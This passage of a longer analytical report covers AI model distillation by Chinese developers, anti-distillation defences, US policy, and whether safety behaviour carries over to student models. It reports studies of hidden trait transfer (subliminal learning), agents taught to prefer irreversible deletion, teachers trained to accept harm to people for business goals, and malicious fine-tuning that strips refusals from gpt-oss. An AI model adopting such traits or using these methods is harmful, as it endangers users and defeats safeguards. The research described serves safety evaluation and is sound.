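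A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers cautioned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

These papers show that the practice is routine and that the people doing it saw no need to hide it, but not that China's best models depend on it. The Shanghai dataset is tiny compared with the totals in Anthropic's letters, and it resembles the university projects that produced Alpaca and Vicuna. The Alibaba paper matters more because Alibaba develops Qwen, but material in extra languages is a small part of what a model needs. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to distill American models.

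### From exchanges to tokens

A count of exchanges says little about the amount of training text, because an exchange can be a one-line answer or a long piece of agent work. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, tried to convert the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He supposed that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gave 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table extends his arithmetic to the other figures and adds a much lower assumption of 1,000 tokens. These are rough estimates of scale, not measurements:

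| Company and period | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 0.15 million | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16.4 million | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 29 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 121 billion | 303 billion |
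| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 1,510 billion | 3,775 billion |

R1's student models trained on about 4.3 billion tokens, and Lambert puts Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set at 20 billion. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alleged total for the spring would be larger than either.

The higher columns probably overstate the useful text by a wide margin. An agent usually sends the whole history of its task with every request, so the same text is counted many times. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and each adds 500 tokens. The thirtieth request carries 15,000 tokens, and the 30 exchanges total 232,500, an average of 7,750 each. But the finished transcript has only 15,000 tokens of distinct text, some of it from tools rather than Claude. Developers also discard much of what they collect. Toucan, for example, discarded over 90% of its transcripts.

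Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and probably the work of a small team. That seems right for a company of DeepSeek's size, although on his assumptions the exchanges would contain nearly as much text as the dataset used to train the models distilled from R1. His judgment does not apply to the 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks of July that Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek, which are about 80 times as many.

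### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. The September advisory similarly called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither offered a measurement of how much distillation contributed.

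Helen Toner, who leads a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, took a middle position in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models, but that this was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up. She argued that distillation can produce training data, but that a developer also needs algorithms, chips and people who know how to use them, and that no amount of querying will copy the teacher's weights.

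In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to estimate how much distillation helps. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI started by asking whether distillation could make up for that gap.

The evidence Epoch AI found is patchy. Training Qwen models on R1's outputs improved their results on graduate-level science questions as much as several times the pretraining compute would have, and the equivalent increase was far larger on the MATH competition problems. Such large savings may apply only to the tested skills, so Epoch AI also looked for models that kept their abilities across many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved.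 OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the ones they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

From this Epoch AI guessed, without much confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. If the factor were three, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform like one with three tenths, which is a large benefit but still leaves it well behind. The R1 comparison is more relevant than Epoch AI thought, because DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's student models on ordinary text. Epoch AI had assumed that they learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which API customers can't see.

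Lambert gave a lower estimate. He wrote in February that Claude's outputs could meaningfully improve a model's later training but were not a crucial factor, because a developer still has to work out how to use them, and text from a good teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse. The gain is largest in areas where the developer has no training process of its own.

After the release of Kimi K3, Lambert went further in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, arguing that distillation matters mainly at the supervised fine-tuning stage and that its share of the final result is shrinking. Reinforcement learning now contributes more, and it requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which no teacher can supply. He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, as the OpenThoughts researchers found with QwQ and R1. He also thought that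 Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too early to have been trained on outputs from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model. The timing does not rule out training on outputs from older Claude models.

The 2026 results on tool-using student models are weak evidence against him. In ToolSpace, training on transcripts closed most of the gap between student and teacher, and reinforcement learning added little. But the reinforcement learning used only 653 tasks, far fewer than a large company would run, so transcripts were bound to account for most of the gain. The teacher was also Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, so a developer can evidently get gains of this kind without training directly on Claude or GPT outputs. If Kimi K3 itself learned from those outputs, though, the gains may still depend on them indirectly.

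Of these answers, "several times the compute" has the best support, though its own author considers it a weak guess. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the American official's view unless Chinese developers contributed very little, and their published work on training methods is evidence against that. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, which several of the projects described earlier rely on.

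### Why benchmark scores cannot settle it

The best open-weight models do score close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index. On that index, it reports, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Just Security puts the lag for Chinese models at about seven months since 2023. The two figures cover different periods and different groups of models, so they don't show that the lag has shrunk.

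The timing fits the American account poorly. SCSP, reading from Epoch AI's chart, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison scored Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. The gap was therefore smallest more than a year before the largest campaigns Anthropic has counted, and it had widened by late 2025, after at least a year of alleged distillation.

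But this doesn't clear the companies either. They may have distilled earlier models without anyone measuring how much, and American developers may have moved faster in 2025. A single release can also shift the gap by several points, and the January 2025 gap was measured just as R1 appeared. SCSP itself cautions that convergence does not establish causation, because the scores cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

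Other causes would produce the same curve. Just Security reports that in February 2026 an American official said DeepSeek had trained its newest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If that is true, some of the apparent saving in compute was compute that nobody had counted. Lambert believes that Chinese developers also focus more on benchmarks, which makes their models look closer than they are. Distillation can have that effect too. SWE-smith's student model came much closer to Claude in Python than in other languages, so an index of mostly Python tests would have exaggerated its progress.

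ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may have abstained from this kind of training, which would make it a useful comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) says that founder Zhang Yiming reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that people inside the industry thought distillation helped. Comparing the companies can't show how much it helped, because ByteDance differs from DeepSeek or Moonshot in its money, staff and aims. A proper test would train the same model with and without the disputed text, and only the accused companies could run it.

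Some researchers have looked for signs that one model was trained on another's outputs by comparing the words and phrases that each uses unusually often. Epoch AI notes that such comparisons could be read as evidence that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but doubts how much weight they deserve. A model can also pick up another model's phrases from web pages, as DeepSeek says of its base model.

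### Terms of service

Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it by contract. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's bar training a competing system without permission.

The companies have rarely enforced these terms. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model developers worried about the terms in 2022 and 2023, then stopped worrying during 2024. He knows of no action against any of the smaller developers. Toner says people largely accept distillation for research as long as the resulting model doesn't compete commercially with the teacher model.

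Stronger legal claims are uncertain. A prosecutor might argue that collecting a model's outputs amounts to taking trade secrets, but Just Security calls that a novel question. It considers a charge of unauthorised access a better fit because the accounts were allegedly fraudulent, though an American court could do little about defendants who stay in China.

### Hidden reasoning and altered outputs

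Because contracts are hard to enforce abroad, companies have tried to make their outputs less useful for training. They began by hiding reasoning traces, the most valuable part. OpenAI's reasoning models never showed theirs in full. Gemini's did at first, and the s1 researchers trained on them, but Google later hid them. Lambert thinks this was probably out of fear of distillation.

To test how much hiding reasoning traces hinders distillation, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's defences. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the second 71.8%. Hiding the traces therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points, but it still became a capable programmer. Allouah and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics.

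In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that newer measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The true reduction may be smaller, because the company can measure only the extraction it recognises. Anthropic acknowledges that distillers could move to less protected models.

The measures have costs for ordinary customers:

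- Developers with new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with some Claude models, and some developers had to change their software.
- The filters wrongly block up to 0.1% of harmless requests. For a business that sends a million requests a month, that could mean 1,000 failures.
- Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests, including those it blocked by mistake.

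Anthropic also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The company points out that the lost revenue gives developers a reason not to act against distillers, who are also customers.

A more aggressive defence is to change the text so that a student model learns badly from it. Allouah and colleagues trained a student on deliberately spoiled traces, which lowered its score, but it regained most of the loss once they gave more weight to the better traces. A careful distiller can therefore undo most of the damage. Honest customers also get the damaged text, and can no longer use it to check how the model reached its answer.

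Customers have already objected to a related measure. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that limited its help with developing frontier language models. The safeguard targeted that subject rather than distillation itself. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that an invisible safeguard could be narrower and quicker to release than a visible one, with very few false positives. After an outcry, it made the safeguard visible and apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). When a model has a hidden safeguard, neither customers nor researchers testing it can tell whether a poor answer is due to the safeguard or a lack of ability.

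### NSTM-4 and later American action

In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He made a narrower claim about the results than the September advisory later did. According to ASIS International's summary, he argued that distillation lets foreign companies offer much cheaper models that seem to match American ones on certain tests. He also warned that they could deliberately strip out security protections. The government promised to share what it knew with American AI companies and help them coordinate.

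The State Department then sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked its diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments, TechRadar (2026) reported. In July, Commerce Department officials raised their concerns with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

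American law offered no obvious way to stop unauthorised distillation. Export controls cover chips, but Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that in June they still did not cover such distillation at scale. Anthropic argues that stricter chip controls would also limit distillation, because a company needs advanced chips to use what it extracts. On 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen that the American and Chinese presidents both planned to attend, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

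Just Security's article argues that blocking accounts will never deter DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, because they expect a large benefit and almost no penalty. It says the US government should first put the companies on the Entity List, which would require a licence for American exports to them. If they continued, the government should cut off their cloud computing for training and sanction the people responsible, and only then freeze the companies out of the American financial system. At each stage, it would state what they had to do to have the measures lifted. The article accepts that China might retaliate by withholding critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes.

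Toner gave the Senate nearly the opposite advice. She warned against measures aimed only at distillation, since nobody knows how much it matters or whether anyone can prevent it. Looking for distillers takes staff time away from looking for hackers, and rules on how companies may sell their models could hurt the companies more than their rivals. She recommended steps that would help against several threats, such as better security and clearer antitrust guidance. Companies already exchange some information about suspected distillers, but their lawyers advise them to limit this in case it looks like collusion.

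### The case for allowing it

Everyone in the dispute accepts some distillation. Anthropic calls it a legitimate training method and says frontier companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. SCSP objects to the lack of authorisation. So the disagreement is about whether a model's owner should be able to decide who trains on its outputs.

One argument against giving owners that power is that American companies trained their own models on text from the internet, often without the consent of the people who wrote it. Just Security treats this as a serious objection to its own proposal. The objection weakens the claim that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse the use of false accounts.

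Another argument is that distillation helps people who have little computing power. Lambert describes it as a shortcut to more compute for anyone, because a team can pay for answers as it goes instead of buying a cluster. Almost every student model in the earlier sections came from a university or small group working this way. Filters that detect distillers may mistake these groups for rival companies, since both send many similar prompts.

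Lambert also doubts that a ban could work, because a company that sells access to its model through many channels cannot control what every customer does with the outputs. He thinks it would be easier to stop chip shipments. The surest protection would be to offer the strongest models only inside the company's own products, but he expects no leading developer to give up its API. However, Anthropic's October figures suggest that a determined company can at least make distillation much slower and more expensive.

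American developers have also trained models on the outputs of Chinese ones. The OpenThoughts researchers took their final set of traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Lambert lists the American model Olmo 3 among those that used OpenThoughts in their recipes. Toucan's teachers included Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B. None of this required an account or the developers' approval, because they had released the weights. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained its models on data from DeepSeek's, but presents this as hearsay.

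Strong open-weight models make it less useful for American policy to restrict training on Claude and GPT outputs, since developers can train on Kimi K3's outputs instead. But if some of Kimi K3's ability comes from Claude, effective restrictions would eventually also leave Western universities with weaker open-weight models to train on.

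## Whether safety behaviour carries over to the student

Part of the American case against distillation is about safety. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and then that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The second claim is weaker because it allows exceptions, and the post includes no safety test of a distilled model to support either. Other researchers have tested whether students copy their teachers' refusals, whether they keep refusals they already had, and whether they pick up traits that nobody chose to teach.

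### Copying the teacher's refusals

Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers and also measured how toxic its writing was. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a language model into abuse or obscenity, and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. The students had learned to steer away from such prompts much as ChatGPT does. They wrote less toxic text than their base models, and the scores improved as the amount of ChatGPT data grew.

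This is good evidence that a student can copy the manner of a refusal, but weak evidence that it would resist misuse. Perspective measures how offensive a text is, so polite instructions for stealing from a stranger's bank account would score well. Nobody in the test tried to talk the students out of refusing. LLaMA also had no earlier safety training, so imitating ChatGPT could teach it a lot of safe behaviour and had almost none to erase.

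A student can copy refusals only if its training data contains some. Chat datasets usually do, but software repair transcripts contain very few. If Claude had refused one of SWE-smith's repair tasks, the project's tests would have failed and the researchers would have discarded the attempt. Anthropic says the Chinese companies mostly wanted coding and tool use from Claude, and such text would teach a student little about when to refuse.

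The teacher also needs to refuse harmful requests reliably if the student is to copy that behaviour. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against DeepSeek-R1.

### Losing refusals the student already had

Many students start as chat models whose developers have already trained them to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured what harmless training data does to those refusals. They collected 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 mark every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst mark, before and after one pass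 through the data:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the Alpaca answers, so training on them is distillation. People wrote the Dolly answers, and training on them weakened refusals too, so the damage seems to come from further training in general. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful works against it. A dataset where nearly every request gets a helpful answer contains few examples of refusal. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

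Qi and colleagues tried to restore refusals by adding harmful requests paired with safe answers to the Alpaca data and training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. The rate of harmful answers was 21.8% with 250 such examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. At best, this reversed a little under half of the increase in harmful answers caused by training on Alpaca alone, and adding more than 250 examples made no clear difference. The researchers point out that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make the original model safe, which a few hundred example answers may not be able to replace.

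### Safety tests of R1's students

R1's six students never had the reinforcement learning for harmlessness that R1 itself received. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company China Unicom, tested them in Chinese. One part of the test asks the model to recognise risky content in multiple-choice questions. The other asks risky questions that the model should decline, preferably while guiding the user towards something better. For comparison, they tested an instruction-trained Qwen or Llama model of the same size as each student. They then trained the students on a further 50,000 or so examples, a mixture of safety answers and worked reasoning. The averages were:

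| Models | Recognised risky content | Declined | Responded responsibly | Gave a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison models | 76.2% | 60.7% | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| R1's students | 74.0% | 59.4% | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Students after safety training | 83.1% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.6% |

R1's students declined to answer about as often as the comparison models and gave fewer harmful answers, though the results varied with size. The smallest student gave harmful answers to 7.1% of the questions, against 15.8% for its comparison model. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students gave harmful answers to 1.3% and 0.9%, where their comparison models had given none. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 463 questions, which would make those increases six and four answers. The losses were clearer on other measures, with two students giving responsible answers 13 points less often than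 their comparison models and all six doing worse at recognising discrimination.

Not all of these comparisons show the same model before and after training on a teacher's outputs. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-32B, but Zhang and colleagues compared it with the Instruct version, which Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions. The student declined 62.9% of the risky questions and the Instruct model 63.7%. Since the student never had Alibaba's further training, it must have learned to decline from DeepSeek's examples or from pretraining. The result is therefore better evidence of whether a student copies refusals than of whether it keeps the ones it had.

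Arrieta and Ugarte (2025) ran 1,260 test prompts in English for *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* and judged 12% of the answers from R1's "70b version" unsafe, against 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Its size suggests that this R1 model was the largest of the distilled students. The study doesn't show what distillation changed, because it compares two companies' products and gives no score for the Llama model that the student started from.

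Safety training after distillation only slightly lowered the R1 models' math and coding scores. The largest drop on the MATH-500 problems was 3.1 points, and coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. But when Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, gave several distilled students supervised fine-tuning on safety data, the students became less safe. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, complied with 21% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test before the fine-tuning and 60% after it. Its accuracy on exam questions also fell, from 55% to 42%.

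Tang and Yen had more success with preference training, which shows the model two answers to the same request and trains it to favour the better one. It cut the student's compliance with harmful requests from 21% to 7% without reducing its exam accuracy. The drop in exam accuracy after supervised fine-tuning suggests that supervised fine-tuning had damaged the student more generally. Zhang and colleagues had included reasoning examples to prevent such damage, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that those examples explain their better result.

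### A love of cats, taught with numbers

Refusals are at least visible in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student:

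1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that it reads before the user's text, telling it to love cats.
2. They asked it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, a teacher of this kind might reply 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, without the instruction about cats.
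5. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

After training on 25,800 lists, a student named the cat in 87% of its answers. The researchers had used the most restricted form of LoRA, which can change each of the model's weight matrices in only one direction. When they let training change all the weights freely, the student named the cat in only 3% of its answers, but with 500,000 lists it also developed a strong preference for cats.

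That result corrects an earlier one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer when training all the weights and the most transfer at a middle LoRA setting, but it used the same learning rate for every setting. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each setting, the most restricted students learned the preference best. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) also found that the effect does not need LoRA, although it does not occur reliably for every trait and model.

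Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions. A student with enough freedom can memorise individual lists, but a restricted one has to find a small change that fits all of them, such as developing a preference for cats.

### Why teacher and student usually need the same base

A theorem about small training steps shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and some training then moves the teacher a small distance d, to θ₀ + d. For a given input, let J be the matrix that turns a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If one small training step reduces the squared difference, it changes the student's weights by

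Δ = η JᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product with d shows whether the student has moved the same way as the teacher:

d · Δ = η ‖Jd‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. For any input, the student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. This holds even if the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned, such as lists of numbers when d came from training the teacher to love cats. If d was one small step towards some goal, the student's step also brings the student closer to that goal or makes no difference.

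The guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons. Even when the starting weights are the same, the theorem gives only the direction of one small step, so it cannot predict how far the student will move over thousands of steps.

Cloud and colleagues also devised a small demonstration, which Feng and colleagues repeated. A network for recognising handwritten digits has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and learns only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify digits even though it never sees one during training.

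In language models, this transfer nearly disappears when the student has a different base model from the teacher. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

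GPT-4 does not share a base with Llama or Qwen, so students built on them should pick up very little from GPT-4 in this way. The effect is a bigger concern for developers who use specialised copies of a model to teach the same model, as the makers of DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 did. It also matters when a model rewrites its own training data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a preference can pass through faithful paraphrases, even of text that contradicts it.

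Such a trait can last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on numbers the teacher generated. They trained each later copy on the previous copy's numbers. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the owl-preferring teachers'. A behavioural test under one system prompt can therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

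### Traits that cross between different models

Traits pass between unrelated models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. In an experiment called phantom transfer, Andrew Draganov and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a fondness for Catholicism, and had it answer the instructions in the Alpaca dataset. They removed every answer in which a rule or another model detected the preference, but students from other model families still acquired it when trained on the remaining answers.

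Simple leakage may explain this result. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers contained words such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A stricter judge rejected about half of the answers with these words and 2% of the others. Students trained on a new dataset filtered by that judge named Catholicism at most about half as often. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that carefully selected preference-training data can also pass hidden traits to different student models.

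For agents, the evidence of transfer between models is weaker than it first looks. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to delete things when it could have archived or suspended them. They had it produce transcripts of harmless tasks, removed any that mentioned deletion, and trained students on the rest. Given ambiguous requests, such as dealing with a suspicious file, a Llama student of the same size chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% before training.

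The rate for a Qwen student of the same teacher rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%, but its three training runs ended at 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%. Llama students trained on transcripts from two harmless teachers also rose, by about 6 and 15 points, so the Qwen student's increase of 9 points could come from the style of the transcripts. The evidence for the Llama student of the original teacher is stronger. When the researchers let it investigate before acting and carried out its tool calls, 33.9% of its attempts destroyed something irreversibly, compared with 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned to choose reversible actions.

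Tang and Yen have the best evidence that an attitude to safety can cross between unrelated models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in order to reach a goal, and another to avoid it, using the same 22 scenarios. Both copies and the original then answered ordinary science and technology questions. The researchers trained students only on correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They tested each student on ManagerBench, where a model has to choose between meeting a business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often the students avoided the harm:

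| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Granite is IBM's model, so the effect does not depend on a shared base model. For Granite, most of the signal came from the about 2% of tokens where the two trained teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these tokens out of the loss removed 59% of the difference between the two Granite students, but only 29% of the difference between the Qwen students. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. Preference training made the harm-accepting teacher's students more careful, but they still avoided harm less often than the original teacher's students did after the same training.

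Tang and Yen built these teachers to differ sharply. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and the Granite students hardly differed. The students' compliance with openly harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers' attitudes. A student can therefore become more willing to put people at risk for a business goal while refusing openly harmful requests about as often as before, and a test of refusals alone would miss the change.

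### Do distilled models lack safeguards?

Anthropic's weaker claim, that a distilled model is unlikely to retain its teacher's safeguards, is reasonable for a student trained only on coding or tool-use transcripts. Its stronger claim, that distilled models lack safeguards, is wrong as a general rule. Models distilled from R1 refused risky questions about as often as ordinary chat models of the same size, and refused more often after a modest amount of safety training.

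Tang and Yen found that students became more careful after training only on a harm-avoiding teacher's science answers. This suggests that a cautious commercial model could also pass on some of its caution without the distiller intending it. Nobody has shown this for Claude or GPT, which may be less cautious than a teacher built for the experiment. A direct test would train one copy of a base model on Claude's transcripts and another copy on a different teacher's, then compare how the two students respond to harmful requests and risky decisions.

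A company can protect a commercial model with measures outside the model, such as filtering requests and answers and closing the accounts of people who misuse the service. A student model cannot learn these measures from the teacher's text. A company that distils a model can add its own filters if it offers the student through an API. If it releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the student without filters, as they can with any open-weight model.

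## Testing open weights before and after release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train them further. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in November 2024, three months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Yang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on transcripts from Claude, its score on software repair rose nearly sixfold. Alibaba could not have tested for this before release, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not exist yet. Software repair is harmless, but later training could also add a skill that the developer would never have released, and the developer could not take the weights back.

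*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that later served as one of Toucan's teachers and that people download more than three million times a month. Developers also cannot monitor how people use downloaded weights.

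Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs can raise the open model's hazardous capability, even when those outputs look harmless. A developer therefore can't rely on other companies' safeguards to prevent this, and has to estimate before releasing weights what harmful capabilities other people could add to the model.

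### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if an attacker modified it. Before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, they trained a near-final version to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and did not release the resulting weights.

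The researchers imagined an attacker as a skilled team that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which were probably better than those most attackers would have. It was easy to train the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests, and the model could still answer graduate-level science questions about as well as before.

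Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the threshold. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what people could already download.

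### Results in biology

Most of the biology tests used harmless questions about laboratory work as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The last row of the table covers four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks:

| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
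| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an unpublished procedure failed | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | Virology and molecular biology | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |

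A developer who tests only the released version of a model can miss abilities hidden by its refusals. On the Gryphon test, the released version scored zero because it refused every question, but the fine-tuned model, which no longer refused, scored above the experts' mark of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, however, the fine-tuned model stayed below the experts' 54%, even though the researchers had trained it specifically to find the kind of errors that test covers.

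The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's models in the same way, so those models' scores likely understate their worst cases. On TroubleshootingBench, though, gpt-oss beat the other open models even before the extra fine-tuning.

OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but this seems to have made little difference. When neither model refused, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut back in this way.

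### Results in cybersecurity

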